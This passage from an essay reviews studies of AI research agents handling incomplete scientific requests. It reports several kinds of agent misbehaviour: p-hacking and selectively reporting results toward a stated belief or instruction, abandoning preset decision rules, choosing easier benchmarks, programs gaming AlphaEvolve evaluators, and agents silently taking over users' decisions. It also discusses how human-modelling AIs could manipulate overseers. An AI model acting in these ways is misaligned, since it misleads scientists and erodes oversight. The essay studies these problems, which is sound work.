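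The comparison doesn't show how much the unwritten standard lowered performance in the shadow evaluations, because S − U requires the same tasks and graders for both terms. One study used machine-learning questions and had the original authors judge whole papers. The other covered mostly physics, chemistry and materials science, and had a model grade with a checklist. Their findings on honesty also differ. Kirgis and colleagues found no significant misrepresentation in Opus 4.8's final papers, while Lee and colleagues, using a stricter check, found fault with the same model every time.

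### What scientists corrected in an AI's draft

The way Lee and colleagues prepared the specifications gives more direct evidence of what an agent doesn't know. Each scientist described the follow-up in two or three sentences, along with any important constraints and the criteria for success. Claude Opus 5 expanded this into a full specification and a set of rubrics, which the scientists corrected line by line, making 112 edits. The table groups the edits by what they changed, though some could go in more than one row.

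| What the edit did | Number of edits | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Added a check, control, measurement or safeguard | 34 | Exclude reference calculations that had not converged |
| Corrected or completed a technical detail | 31 | Count the kind of quantum gate that the software actually produces |
| Relaxed or removed a requirement | 20 | Make it optional to prove that a failure is fundamental |
| Changed what the agent must commit to first | 14 | Choose the model before the phenomenon |
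| Changed only wording, layout or background | 7 | Remove stray formatting marks |
| Defined an unclear term | 6 | Replace "vast majority" with at least four of five |

Many of the added checks are things specialists expect without saying so. In one plasma task, the draft allowed a smaller, coarser simulation if the agent documented the change and reproduced one published result. The scientist added: "Should ensure resolution is sufficient to achieve numerical convergence." This is much the same expectation as the engineer's second mesh, and numerical settings were also what models most often overlooked in SCICONVBENCH. In a task that compared two models of the forces between metal atoms, the scientist added that both "must use the exact same training set". In a third task, the draft included a check that a repaired program now worked where it had failed before, and the scientist also wanted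 evidence that it still worked where it had succeeded.

A few edits cleared up ambiguities that an outsider would hardly notice. The draft for the plasma task asked whether the agent had reported results for all "seeds", meaning the numbers that start a random simulation. The scientist added that "this does not refer to seed lasers", because physicists in that field also call one of the laser beams a seed.

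The 14 edits about what to commit to first all make the same correction to one task, which involved adding a new interaction to a quantum-computer model of plasma waves. In the draft, Claude told the agent to choose a plasma phenomenon and then model it. The scientist explained that it isn't clear what each way of adding the interaction would describe, so the agent should choose the interaction first and then find out which phenomenon it captures. Claude's draft was detailed and plausible, but its steps were in the wrong order. An agent working directly from the scientist's short description could have made the same mistake and reported its results without anyone correcting the plan.

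The draft also demanded too much in places. Besides making some proofs optional, scientists allowed changes to a model's architecture that the draft had banned and accepted a paragraph on computing costs instead of a whole subsection. So an agent that doesn't know a scientist's standard can't compensate by being as strict as possible, because it would spend effort on requirements the scientist doesn't have.

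The number of edits isn't an error rate, because scientists often corrected the same point twice, once in the specification and again in the rubric. One task had 31 edits and another had only one, which could mean that the second draft was better or that its reviewer was busier. People checking a draft may also accept requirements they would never have written, so some of the record-keeping rules that many papers broke may have begun as Claude's idea of good practice.

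### Faults that scientists saw only in the finished papers

Even this editing didn't capture everything the scientists cared about. Lee and colleagues later gave the scientists three agent-written papers for each original, without saying which agent wrote which. They then compared the scientists' criticisms with the rubrics and the AI judge's verdicts.

| Question to the scientist | Criticisms | Covered by the rubrics (%) | AI judge agreed, where covered (%) |
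|---|---|---|---|
| Did the paper achieve the goal of the follow-up? | 41 | 100 | 100 |
| What are its major weaknesses? | 133 | 94 | 83 |
| Is it close to your own paper in quality or impact? | 73 | 75 | 64 |

The perfect agreement in the first row is weaker evidence than it looks, because the comparison counts only criticisms. A judge that found fault with everything would score just as well. Nobody has shown that the AI judge would recognise a paper that a scientist considered successful.

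In the last row, about a quarter of the criticisms about quality and impact had no matching item in the rubrics, although the scientists had helped to write them. One criticism was that the papers "do not tell a story". Another was that a paper summarised earlier work without explaining how that work had motivated the new method. The rubric did include an item on motivation, but the judge considered it met because the paper compared its method with many others.

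A longer specification might have prevented the second problem. The first is harder to put into a checklist, and a scientist may not think of it until they receive a dull paper. For a standard like this, feedback on a draft is probably more useful than further questions at the start.

### Standards inside one organisation

Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, has tested models on its own everyday work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) describe tasks such as graphic design and planning research projects, which require a model to gather context and use tools. They graded the results by the standards they expect of human work. The leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each averaged 65%.

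*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported on six models about three weeks later. None met the standard that Epoch sets for its employees, not even Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which top the index of general capability that Epoch compiles from many benchmarks.

A model can therefore lead the index and still fall short in Epoch's everyday work. It may, for example, lack a sense of what colleagues expect. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the blogger thezvi argues that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted. That would fit Epoch's result, but it is one person's impression rather than a measurement.

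The models could equally have known what Epoch expected and failed to deliver it. Running the same tasks with and without the full grading rubric in the request would help show how much each explanation contributes.

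## What goes wrong when an agent reads too much into a request?

An agent that reads too much into a request may guess which result the scientist hopes for and steer the analysis towards it, or make choices the scientist would have wanted to make themselves. When researchers told agents to look for support for a hypothesis, one agent went from usually rejecting it to nearly always accepting it on the same data. The evidence is mixed on whether agents also do this when they are only told what the scientist believes.

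### Hoping for an answer and wanting the truth

Suppose the engineer adds, "I hope it doesn't shed, because we've already ordered the rods." The water moves at 10 cm/s, so the rod does shed vortices. But an agent trying to please the engineer could still conclude that it doesn't by using a method that looks respectable, such as simulating half the channel and mirroring the result.

The engineer hopes the rod isn't trembling, but a false "no" would leave it trembling without the engineer knowing. When that hope conflicts with the engineer's wish to know, the agent should choose the method that will find the true answer. It can check its choice by asking whether it would have used the same method if the engineer had hoped for the opposite answer. The agent can still use the hope to decide what to do next, such as pointing out that this rod would stop shedding below about 5 cm/s.

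Some scientists ask outright for the most favourable analysis, and they may have a good reason, such as finding out how strong a case the data could support. An agent can honestly provide one if it labels the result as a best case and reports how many analyses it tried.

That number matters a lot in statistics. If an effect doesn't exist, a sound test at the usual 5% threshold still gives a significant result in the hoped-for direction about 2.5% of the time. An agent that runs k independent tests and reports the best one gets such a result with probability

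1 − 0.975ᵏ

which is 40% for 20 tests and 92% for 100. Tests on the same data overlap, so the real figures are lower, but the chance still rises with every attempt. Searching for significance in this way is called p-hacking.

### From a stated belief to an instruction

Human analysts often disagree even without p-hacking. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026) describes a study in which 29 teams used the same data to test whether soccer referees give more red cards to dark-skinned players. Twenty teams found significant evidence of bias and nine didn't.

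Bertran and colleagues gave AI analysts the same data, plus data from a trial of AI assistance for programmers and a long-running US election survey. They ran 4,946 analyses with Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and two Qwen3 models. Each analyst received a hypothesis and the exact quantity to estimate, but chose how to clean the data, what to control for and which statistical model to fit. On the election survey, estimates ranged from negative to positive even among analyses that passed an audit.

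The prompt came in five versions. One was neutral, one called the hypothesis plausible, one called it implausible, and two encouraged the agent to find support for it, the stronger of them by p-hacking. The share of runs that supported the hypothesis was higher with the most encouraging version than with the most sceptical one, by 34 percentage points on the election survey and 66 on the programming trial. Calling the hypothesis plausible instead of implausible made only a modest difference.

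An AI auditor that could read each full transcript caught some of this. It rejected 23% of runs with the neutral prompt and 57% with the strongest encouragement. Rejecting these runs narrowed the gap between prompts but didn't close it.

Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, separated a stated belief from an instruction more clearly. Their agents used international survey data to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policy. Some prompts opened by describing the agent as a social scientist who believes it does. Others told the agent to try several defensible approaches and select the results that best fit the hypothesis. The table shows how many runs out of 20 supported the hypothesis.

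| Agent | Neutral prompt | Stated belief | Told to select supporting results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (Opus 4.7) | 2 | 5 | 18 |
| Codex (GPT-5.5) | 3 | 4 | 5 |

The small increases after a stated belief could easily be chance. The instruction greatly changed Claude Code's verdicts, although its estimates changed little. The share of estimates that were significantly negative rose from 18.7% to 26.0%, which is within the margin of error.

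Alizadeh and colleagues attribute the swing mostly to Claude Code leaving out explicit rules for when the evidence would count as support. Their counts suggest this is only part of the explanation, because the number of plans without a rule rose only from 9 to 12 out of 20. Among the runs that had a rule, none of the 11 with the neutral prompt supported the hypothesis, compared with at least six of the eight with the instruction. Claude Code apparently also stopped applying the rules it had written, since only two of the 20 conclusions quoted a rule set in advance, down from ten with the neutral prompt.

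Claude Code was following an explicit instruction, not reading too much into a request. The belief prompt is a better test of overreading. Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) found in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* that a belief alone could be enough. They note that two earlier studies, Bertran's and *Do Claude Code and Codex p-Hack?* by Asher, Malzahn and colleagues, found only modest shifts without explicit prompting.

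Miao and colleagues used the same survey programme and a very similar question about immigration. They gave Claude Code, running on Sonnet 4.6, a short paragraph stating a belief for or against immigration and told it to analyse the data rigorously. Each agent fitted ten statistical models in each of ten rounds, then chose one of the 100 to report. The agents' reported effects differed in the direction of their assigned beliefs, and the gap was 72% as large as the gap between human researchers with opposing views. The same thing happened with questions about coffee and health, social media and teenagers' mental health, and gut bacteria and body mass. A smaller gap remained even after Miao and colleagues shuffled the immigration data to remove any real relationship.

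In the first round, agents with opposing beliefs got nearly identical results, but they diverged as they decided what to try next. Two agents saw similar, slightly negative estimates from a simple regression. The anti-immigration agent recorded them as a consistent finding, while the pro-immigration agent suspected that differences between countries were distorting the estimates and planned an adjustment. The adjustment was reasonable, and across all the logged analyses it made a positive result a little less likely. But questioning only unwelcome results is biased, and an agent that does this will tend to keep looking until it finds a welcome one.

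The steering was hard to spot in the final reports. An AI reviewer found no major methodological error in 86% of them, and a majority of human reviewers passed 31 of the 40 they checked. The human reviewers often disagreed with one another, so a pass is weak evidence that an analysis was sound.

Several differences could explain why a belief mattered in Miao's study and not in Alizadeh's. Miao and colleagues compared opposing beliefs with each other, while Alizadeh and colleagues compared one belief with none, and the two studies used different models. Perhaps most importantly, Miao's agents had to pick a single result after seeing a hundred, whereas Alizadeh and colleagues averaged the estimates from each run, which would hide a selective final choice. Scientists usually want one main result, so the risk is worth taking seriously. It also applies to agents whose user profiles list the researcher's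 beliefs, as MyScholarQA's did.

Agents can also favour flattering results when nobody has said what they hope to find. *Hidden Pitfalls of AI Scientist Agents* (Kasirzadeh, 2025) tested two open-source systems that carry out machine-learning research and found that the systems chose easier benchmarks and selected results after seeing them.

### Choices the scientist never made

An agent may take over decisions that belong to the scientist even when it favours no particular result. It does this when it resolves an ambiguity without telling the scientist, even if it guesses right. The agents in the shadow evaluations also did this when they dropped their most ambitious targets within a day, according to AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*.

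Kim, Mindel and colleagues (2026), in *I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions*, developed a way to measure who shaped the goals of a joint project. Their tool, CoTrace, uses language models to divide a conversation into desired outcomes and the separate requirements that each outcome should meet. It labels each action as shaping a goal, carrying it out or neither, and scores how strongly the action influenced each requirement. The contribution of participant p, in role ρ, to requirement r is

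M(p, ρ, r) = Σ I(a → r)

where the sum covers every action a that p performed in that role, and I is the influence score. Suppose the agent asks whether the pump's full range matters and the engineer replies, "Yes, cover all of it." The engineer created the requirement, but the agent's question also gets credit for prompting it.

Kim and colleagues applied this to 638 real conversations with chatbots about programming, data analysis, writing and planning. People did 75–89% of the goal-shaping, and the models did nearly all of the execution. But the models' share of the goal-shaping was larger for detailed requirements, reaching 47% in data analysis.

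They then tried to change the share of requirements that the assistant created, using simulations where language models played both the user and the assistant. The share was normally 31%. It rose to 51% when the user asked open questions that invited the assistant to decide, and to 70% when the user gave only vague directions. The increase from vagueness was smaller within each of the two settings, at 32 and 18 points, so the overall increase of 39 points may be an overestimate. In one session, the user suggested two navigation problems that might be relevant to a literature review. The assistant turned this suggestion into several firm requirements, including that the review be a single narrative without subheadings.

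Requiring the assistant to send a message before each tool call raised its share of requirements from 24.5% to 42.9%. This doesn't necessarily mean that it made more of the decisions, because an agent that works silently also makes choices but may never state them in a form that CoTrace can count. A low share could therefore mean that an agent respected the user's wishes or that it left its own decisions unstated. The number of additional requirements also had almost no correlation with the quality of the result.

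Ten people planned a trip with a chatbot and then looked at CoTrace's analysis of the conversation. Afterward, they rated their own contribution to carrying out the task 1.8 points lower on a five-point scale. Their ratings of how much the AI had shaped their goals changed by 1.6 points on average, but some rose and others fell, for a net change of −0.4. The study therefore doesn't show that people generally underestimate this influence. Nine of the ten noticed something new about the collaboration. One agreed with the final plan but said, "I didn't necessarily make the micro decisions".

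An agent's influence over small decisions may not matter when someone is planning a trip. But a scientist has to defend such decisions to reviewers, and some of them may determine the result. Some influence is still welcome, because people often form their preferences by reacting to a draft.

### Where scientists want to decide

*Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) examined how 1,819 academic scientists used ChatGPT. When exploring research directions, the scientists often asked it to propose what to investigate. When developing a specific research question, they typically supplied the question themselves and asked for help refining or evaluating it. An agent that replaced the question with a better one might therefore overstep, even though many of the same scientists would welcome suggestions earlier. However, these usage records don't show what the scientists wanted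 to keep for themselves.

Ai2, a research institute that builds open AI models and research agents, asked 17 scientists about this more directly. Ai2's *Where scientists draw the line on AI agents* (November 2026) reports that many would gladly hand over time-consuming work such as processing large datasets, writing code, documenting procedures and doing routine administration. They wanted to be able to check which sources an agent had left out, which files it had opened and whether it had followed the requested method. Some worried about a literature-review version of p-hacking, in which tools retrieve only the studies that support a favoured hypothesis.

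Ai2 groups the interviewees' concerns about trust under validation, privacy, objectivity, accountability and transparency. A scientist may reject even a correct answer if the agent read confidential files without permission, or if nobody can reconstruct how it reached the result.

EconoTimes' *Ai2 study finds scientists want checks on AI research agents* (2026) reports that the scientists interviewed did not agree on a single boundary for acceptable AI use across scientific tasks. One early-career biologist deliberately limited AI use while learning skills they hoped to teach. Another researcher doubted that a correct result was enough if the person responsible for it had learned nothing. The interviewees were also divided between excitement about faster progress and concern about what role would remain for human scientists.

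An agent can't settle this disagreement by learning what scientists in general prefer. The same analysis could be a chore for one person and essential training for another, and both might make the same request. The 17 interviewees were all US researchers from a network that Ai2 had built through earlier surveys, so the interviews are better evidence of the range of views than of how common each one is.

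### Remedies and their limits

The simplest remedy is for the agent to list its assumptions and planned steps before it starts. In *From Overload to Insights* (2026), a study of AI support for scientists working with complex data, such a checklist let participants inspect and adjust the plan. But a list of the choices behind one analysis doesn't show how many others the agent tried and dropped. Miao's reviewers saw the outcome, sample, controls and statistical method of each analysis, and still passed most of them. The agent would also need to list its abandoned analyses. Bertran and colleagues argue that researchers should publish their prompts too, which would expose an instruction to find support.

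Another remedy is to run many defensible analyses and report the whole range. Miao and colleagues collected 4,392 analyses of the immigration question that passed review, for about $100. Of these, 71% gave a negative estimate. To judge how unusual a reported result is, they calculate what they call an m-value:

m = 2 × min(share of analyses at or below the result, share at or above it)

One human team reported a very strong negative effect (z = −12.2) with an m-value of 0.03, so only about 1.5% of the agents' analyses were at least as negative. Overall, 13.5% of the human results had an m-value below 0.05, compared with the 5% or so expected if the human analyses had been typical of the agents' range.

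Miao and colleagues see this as a sign of selective reporting, but people and agents may also prefer different methods. About a fifth of the human analyses used methods that didn't appear among the agents' analyses. *AI “Errors”* (2026), which compared AI models with 164 human teams, found that the models concentrated on a narrow set of approaches and that their estimates on complex tasks were systematically shifted. Agreement among a hundred AI analysts may therefore reflect a shared habit. The majority can also be wrong. If nine out of ten simulations of the rod model only half the channel and mirror it, those nine will show no vortices and the correct one will look like an outlier.

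The scientist can also preregister the plan, fixing it before anyone sees the results. When Bertran and colleagues gave agents the documented method of one team from the soccer study, the agents' estimates clustered around that team's own. Bertran's analysts were all asked to estimate the same quantity and still reached opposite conclusions, so the plan also needs to cover the data, the controls, the model and the rule for reaching a verdict. The agent then has to follow the plan. In Alizadeh's study, Claude Code with a neutral prompt planned an average of about 20 models per run but ran about 53.

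A plan offers little protection if the agent has already looked at the results. One of Miao's agents could try 100 models in about 15 minutes for $1.68, so it could easily find a favourable one before writing the plan. The scientist can prevent this by withholding the outcome data until the plan is final. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) argues that ordinary preregistration also fails when a language model generates or labels the data. A researcher could, for instance, try many prompts in private and register the one that worked. The paper proposes registering the analysis for a model that doesn't exist yet.

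Fixed plans work better for testing a definite hypothesis than for exploring. Ai2 points out that scientific work rarely follows a fixed plan, because an unexpected result or a new paper can change what is worth doing. One compromise is to let the agent explore part of the data freely, then agree on a plan and a decision rule, and run the plan once on the rest. This leaves less data for the final test, so it works poorly when the dataset is small.

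## Does good research assistance require a model of the scientist?

To handle incomplete requests well, an agent needs some information about what scientists mean, but it doesn't always need a model of the particular person asking. The conventions of the field or one good question to the scientist may be enough. If someone has already turned the goal into a score, the system that pursues the score doesn't need a model of the requester. The nearest controlled evidence comes from programming, where a model of the user helped agents fill in vague requests, but it doesn't show that the same would hold for science.

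### From vague requests to user models

A user model is a representation, explicit or learned, of what a particular requester knows, wants and values. The argument that good assistance requires one has two premises and a conclusion:

- A request usually fits several different tasks.
- The work succeeds only if it does the task the requester meant.
- Therefore, a system that succeeds across many requests must represent what requesters mean.

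The claim that requests fit several tasks is well supported, although some gaps in the requests, like the missing severity in the eczema question, don't affect the result.

The claim about success has two kinds of exception. A proof can be valid whatever the requester had in mind, and the requester may not have meant anything definite yet. Fourati and colleagues draw on Herbert Simon's idea that people look for a good enough result and adjust that standard as they learn what is attainable. The engineer with the rod might accept a vortex frequency within 20% of the true value, then insist on 2% after seeing how quickly the simulation runs. Even a perfect model of what the engineer wanted at the time of the request wouldn't include the 2% requirement.

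The conclusion also goes further than the premises. An agent can ask what the requester meant, or pick the most common reading. If x is the request, y the intended task and z what the agent knows about the person, the most that z can add to the agent's success rate without a question is

E_z[max_y P(y | x, z)] − max_y P(y | x)

Suppose 70% of engineers who send the rod request mean today's flow rate and 30% mean every rate the pump can reach. An agent that assumes today's rate for everyone is right 70% of the time. Suppose also that a quarter of these engineers design pumps, and that 90% of the designers mean the full range, compared with 10% of the others. An agent that knows each engineer's job can then be right 90% of the time, a gain of 20 percentage points. If both groups split 70–30, knowing the job would add nothing. In either case, an agent that asks which rates the engineer means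 could be right nearly every time.

An agent that always picks the common reading of a request still relies on a fact about what requesters mean. But it could have learned that fact from thousands of old requests, without knowing anything about this engineer.

### What "a model of the scientist" could mean

The conclusion could refer to any of three things:

- **Knowledge of a field's conventions.** Specialists in fluid simulation expect a second run on a finer mesh, whoever sends the request.
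- **A general model of what researchers want.** People who ask about vortex shedding often worry about vibration, and most would want to hear about a danger they hadn't asked about.
- **A model of this particular person.** This engineer has distrusted the sensor for a month, always works with water and reads only the first page of a report.

An experiment could separate them by keeping the agent and the request fixed while varying the accompanying information. One run would get the request alone. Others would add a guide to the field's conventions, a description of what researchers generally value, or the engineer's own record. A final run would add a different engineer's record of the same length. The engineer would judge the results without knowing which run produced each one.

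The run with the other engineer's record is an important control, because any description of a user may prompt an agent to think harder about what users want. If the other engineer's record helps as much as the user's own, the benefit didn't come from knowing this user.

### Programming agents with and without a user model

*ToM-SWE* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2025) pairs a coding agent with a second agent that models the user. "ToM" stands for theory of mind, the ability to work out what others think and want. After each session, the second agent summarises what the user intended and preferred, then updates an overall profile of the user. The coding agent can consult the second agent during later sessions.

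They built 15 developer profiles from 453 real coding sessions and gave each profile a history of 20 sessions. They then paired the profiles with 500 software issues, rewritten as vague requests. A simulated user knew the full issue and answered questions in the style of the profile. With Claude Sonnet 4 writing the code, the agent resolved 59.7% of the issues with the user model and 18.1% without it. (The paper's introduction gives 57.4% and 13.5%.)

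That is a very large difference, but it isn't clear how much came from knowing the individual. The code had to pass the same tests whichever developer had sent the request, so the agent couldn't learn a personal standard of success from the profile. The profile may instead have helped the agent get the missing details. Some of the simulated users would answer only one question, or might refuse to answer if asked too many at once.

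On a second benchmark, with vague requests but no user history, the second agent still raised the success rate from 51.9% to 63.4%. That gain probably came from general reasoning about what users mean, or from having another model work on the problem.

The way an agent uses a history also matters. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's success rate fell from 18.7% to 14.4% when the coding agent searched the old sessions itself. On a sample of 100 tasks, a small model, GPT-5 nano, achieved 38.0% as the second agent and added only $0.02 to the cost of each session. Zhou and colleagues didn't report a test with the wrong developer's profile, which would have helped separate personal knowledge from these other effects.

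Seventeen professional developers also used the system in their own work for three weeks. They accepted 74% of its 174 suggestions outright and another 12% with changes. There was no comparison group, so this doesn't show that the user model improved their code. The suggestions worked much less well when a request was extremely vague.

In *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents*, Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2025) treated completing a task and adapting to the user as separate goals. They trained a 36-billion-parameter model with rewards for completing the task, asking questions that were easy to answer, and following the user's preferences for the interaction, such as asking questions only at the start. They then removed rewards to see what changed. The two tasks were finding which functions in a program a bug fix should change and searching documents for a specific answer. All scores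 are out of 100.

| Training | Bug task: success | Bug task: preferences followed | Search task: success | Search task: preferences followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.6 | 69.1 | 18.2 | 64.8 |
| All three rewards | 56.3 | 89.3 | 26.6 | 76.9 |
| No reward for preferences | 55.5 | 47.3 | 26.6 | 55.5 |
| Reward for task success only | 56.8 | 57.4 | 25.5 | 48.2 |

When Sun and colleagues removed the reward for following users' preferences, the model followed them far less often but did almost as well at the tasks. An agent can evidently find the right answer while ignoring how the user likes to work. However, the change took away a reason to adapt to the user without removing information about the user. The preferences also concerned interaction style, so the experiment can't show whether knowing a scientist's purpose would lead to better research.

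Asking questions made a much clearer difference. On the bug task, a model trained without access to the user scored 44.1 on vague requests and 64.5 on complete ones. The fully trained model, which could ask questions, scored 56.3 on vague requests, recovering about 60% of the loss. The paper's introduction describes the rise from 44.1 to 64.5 as the benefit of interaction, but that doesn't fit the 56.3 in its main results.

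These findings apply only partly to science. Research also involves vague requests and long histories, so scientists' agents may likewise need to condense a history into a profile before it helps. But a bug fix has tests that don't depend on the developer's purpose, while the purpose of an experiment can determine which result is useful. A scientist's next project may also differ from the last one in the ways that matter. Zhou and colleagues leave open whether their method can be used outside software.

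Evidence from research agents so far gives less reason to expect a large benefit from knowing the individual scientist. Deep research agents did worse when requests left out scope than when they left out preferences. In the MyScholarQA pilot, personalising improved the reports but not the proposed actions, so the benefit may depend on which part of the work the agent personalises.

### When the goal is a score

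Some research systems do excellent work with no information about the person using them. AlphaFold, a system from Google DeepMind, predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. Researchers can check the prediction against the shape measured in the laboratory. The right prediction is the same whether the user wants to design a drug or study evolution.

AlphaEvolve, another Google DeepMind system, searches for computer programs that score highly. A language model proposes changes to the best programs so far, and an evaluator, usually supplied by the user, runs and scores each new program. For example, the aim might be to connect 50 points with as many lines as possible without forming a triangle or a four-sided loop. The evaluator could count the lines and subtract a penalty for each forbidden shape.

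In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) tried AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems. It matched the best known solution in most cases and improved on it in several. For one problem, AlphaEvolve found a general construction, and a second AI system proved it correct. A third, AlphaProof, then translated the proof into Lean, a proof-checking language in which a proof's validity doesn't depend on who asked for it.

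Held-out data can serve a similar purpose in the natural sciences. *Benchmarking LLM Abilities on Postdoc-Level Natural Science Problems* (Avanesyan, Boldyrev and colleagues, 2026) presents STEMBench, a set of twelve tasks in particle physics, astrophysics and neuroscience. Each task has a figure of merit, a measure that researchers in the field already use to compare methods. The agents can read how the scoring works but can't see the test data. On seven of the twelve tasks, at least one of eight models had a higher average score than code that reproduced a published expert method.

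These systems show that good research assistance doesn't always need a user model. But they cover only part of science because, as *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) points out, this approach works only in domains that have evaluators.

### Who chose the score?

Whoever designs a score has to decide what matters. One STEMBench task asks for an interval that should contain a quantity related to the Higgs boson. A narrow interval is more useful, but the score penalises a method whose intervals miss the true value too often. The agent doesn't have to work out that a physicist would care about both, because the scoring rule already includes the trade-off.

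Avanesyan and colleagues first combined three kinds of inference about brain models into one neuroscience task, but split it into three after finding that a high score on one kind could hide failure on another. In two tasks about the Sun, they added checks so that a method couldn't win by reproducing the observed light while getting the physical conditions wrong.

An evaluator can be precise and still measure the wrong thing. In *Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic* (2026), AlphaEvolve searched for a way to measure progress in simplifying singularities, the points where a geometric shape isn't smooth. The evaluator used a fixed list of test cases, so a high score didn't guarantee success on others. The paper stresses that a solution's meaning depends on the test cases, the features available to the program, the penalties and the stopping rules.

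Choosing a score can take many attempts. In *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, Bäuerle, Connors and colleagues (2026) studied 11 mathematicians who ran more than 2,300 AlphaEvolve experiments over three months. In the paper, "intentmaking" means discovering and refining what one wants by running experiments and changing the set-up. During earlier work with experts inside the company, some programs got high scores by returning an unexpected type of value that tricked the evaluator.

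Bäuerle and colleagues built an assistant that turns a user's plain description into a problem statement, a starting program and an evaluator. It also offers a test run, and another agent looks for known ways to cheat the score. In internal tests, users' descriptions often lacked details, and both the descriptions and the assistant's set-ups were sometimes wrong at first. The assistant therefore has to interpret what the mathematician wants, even though the search it prepares does not.

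A fixed score mostly moves the modelling to an earlier stage, and often to a person. With AlphaFold, biologists did much of that work when they agreed on what to predict and how to measure errors. Its users still have to decide whether a protein's shape answers their question. A defender of the original argument could correctly say that the scientist and the system together still need a representation of the goal, but this weaker claim doesn't show that the AI needs a model of the scientist.

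### The safety case against human models

Some safety researchers see a system's ignorance of people as an advantage. Kumar and Garrabrant, in *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), urge caution about building highly capable AI that models human preferences, approval or thinking. They worry that such a system could learn what looks good to people instead of what is good. Human approval would then be weaker evidence that its work was sound, because the system would have learned about the judgement meant to check it.

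Suppose half of an agent's reports are sound, and the engineer accepts 90% of the sound reports and 20% of the unsound ones. The chance that an accepted report is sound is

0.45/(0.45 + 0.10) ≈ 0.82

If the agent learns what convinces this engineer and gets 70% of its unsound reports accepted, the chance falls to

0.45/(0.45 + 0.35) ≈ 0.56

The engineer accepts more reports but has less reason to trust each one. Kumar and Garrabrant compare this with a student who studies past exams instead of the subject. They acknowledge that a system without human models could have a milder version of the problem, because developers who keep fixing a system until they like its output may also select for flaws they can't see.

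Their other main concern is manipulation. A system that predicts people's mistakes well could use that knowledge to exploit them or hide what it is doing. A bug could also do more harm if the system's goal depends on human preferences. In their toy example, a programmer gets the sign of the objective wrong, so the system pursues the opposite of what people want.

The programming studies show that users can approve of failed work, but they don't show that agents manipulate users into doing so. In Zhou and colleagues' benchmark, simulated users gave high satisfaction scores to failed work more often when the agent had a user model (21.5%, compared with 8.8%). The researchers examined 44 of these cases and concluded that users were rewarding clear communication and careful investigation, and weren't being misled. A developer who trained an agent on satisfaction alone could still reward failed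 work.

The danger also depends on what the agent knows. Knowing that specialists expect a finer mesh helps it produce a sound simulation, while knowing that this engineer never checks boundary conditions mainly helps it get an unsound one accepted.

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose Scientist AI, a system that would explain observations and estimate probabilities without pursuing goals in the world. It could help with experiments by generating rival theories and suggesting tests likely to distinguish them. People would then run or simulate the tests. Bengio and colleagues cite AlphaFold as an example of scientific progress that didn't require an agent.

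Scientist AI could still model people. The proposal separates "someone wrote X" from "X is true", so the system can explain why a person made a claim without adopting it. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) extends this to goals. If the engineer writes "I hope it doesn't shed", the system should treat the sentence as evidence about the engineer, not as a result to aim for. The paper proves that dangerous predictors would be unlikely under certain assumptions about training, but it gives only requirements, not a finished method, for labeling text in this way.

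A system like this would still receive incomplete questions. If it assigns a 60% chance to the water moving fast enough for shedding, it can report a 60% chance that the rod sheds vortices. That is better than a confident guess, but the engineer has one pump and needs to know what happens at its actual speed. Somebody also has to decide which theories are worth testing.

### The harm of not knowing what people mean

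An agent that doesn't understand people's intentions can also do harm. Kumar and Garrabrant accept that explicit objectives usually leave out things people care about, and that it isn't clear how to automatically turn a vague task into a correct specification without modelling people. Bengio and colleagues list ambiguous goals as one way people could lose control of an agent. They propose a safeguard that would block any action too likely to violate at least one plausible interpretation of a safety rule.

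Covering every possible meaning of an instruction works better for safety rules than for research requests. An agent can often avoid everything a rule might forbid, but it doesn't always have the resources to carry out every task a request might mean.

There is much more evidence that today's research agents cause problems by misunderstanding requests than by deliberately manipulating scientists through a user model. This favours giving agents some knowledge of a scientist's intent, but not collecting everything about the scientist, especially since stated beliefs can steer an analysis even when nobody asks for a favourable result.

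### An explicit, editable record of goals

One compromise is to store the scientist's goals where the scientist can see and change them. Molinaro, Tankelevitch and colleagues (2026), in *Goals as a Representational Layer for Human–AI Collaboration*, propose a record organised around seven questions. It would link each task to the larger goals it serves and distinguish what a person has endorsed from what the AI has inferred. A record for the rod might look like this:

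| Question | Entry | Source |
|---|---|---|
| What? | Find out whether the rod sheds vortices | Engineer |
| Who? | The engineer | Engineer |
| Who else? | The colleague who orders the rods | Inferred from an email |
| When? | Before Friday's order | Engineer |
| Where? | The drawing and the pump manual | Engineer |
| Why? | The sensor readings are noisy | Inferred from lab notes, not confirmed |
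| How? | Simulate the flow, then test the rod | Proposed by the agent |

If the engineer confirms the entry under "Why?", the agent has a reason to calculate the vortices' frequency and ask about the rod's stiffness. If the entry is wrong, the engineer can delete it before it affects the work. Molinaro and colleagues recommend that the agent show any inferred goal that changes its plan, and ask for clarification when plausible readings would lead to substantially different commitments.

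The record can also leave out what the engineer hopes for and how they tend to read. A developer could go further by giving the record to the agent that plans the work but not to the one that checks the result. That would preserve some of the independence that Kumar and Garrabrant want, although the checker would still need to know the task and its standards.

No experiment has tested the proposal yet, and an accurate record wouldn't guarantee good work, since agents have broken conditions that scientists wrote out in full. Approving every change could become a chore, and an employer could use the record to monitor people. Molinaro and colleagues cite a study in which people were more likely to act on goals they had set themselves than on better-worded ones from an AI, which is a reason to let scientists write the important entries.

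They note that exploratory work such as research may need goals that stay deliberately provisional. If the noise in the engineer's sensor turns out to come from its electronics, the agent should be ready to question the entry under "What?" instead of continuing to improve its simulations of the rod.
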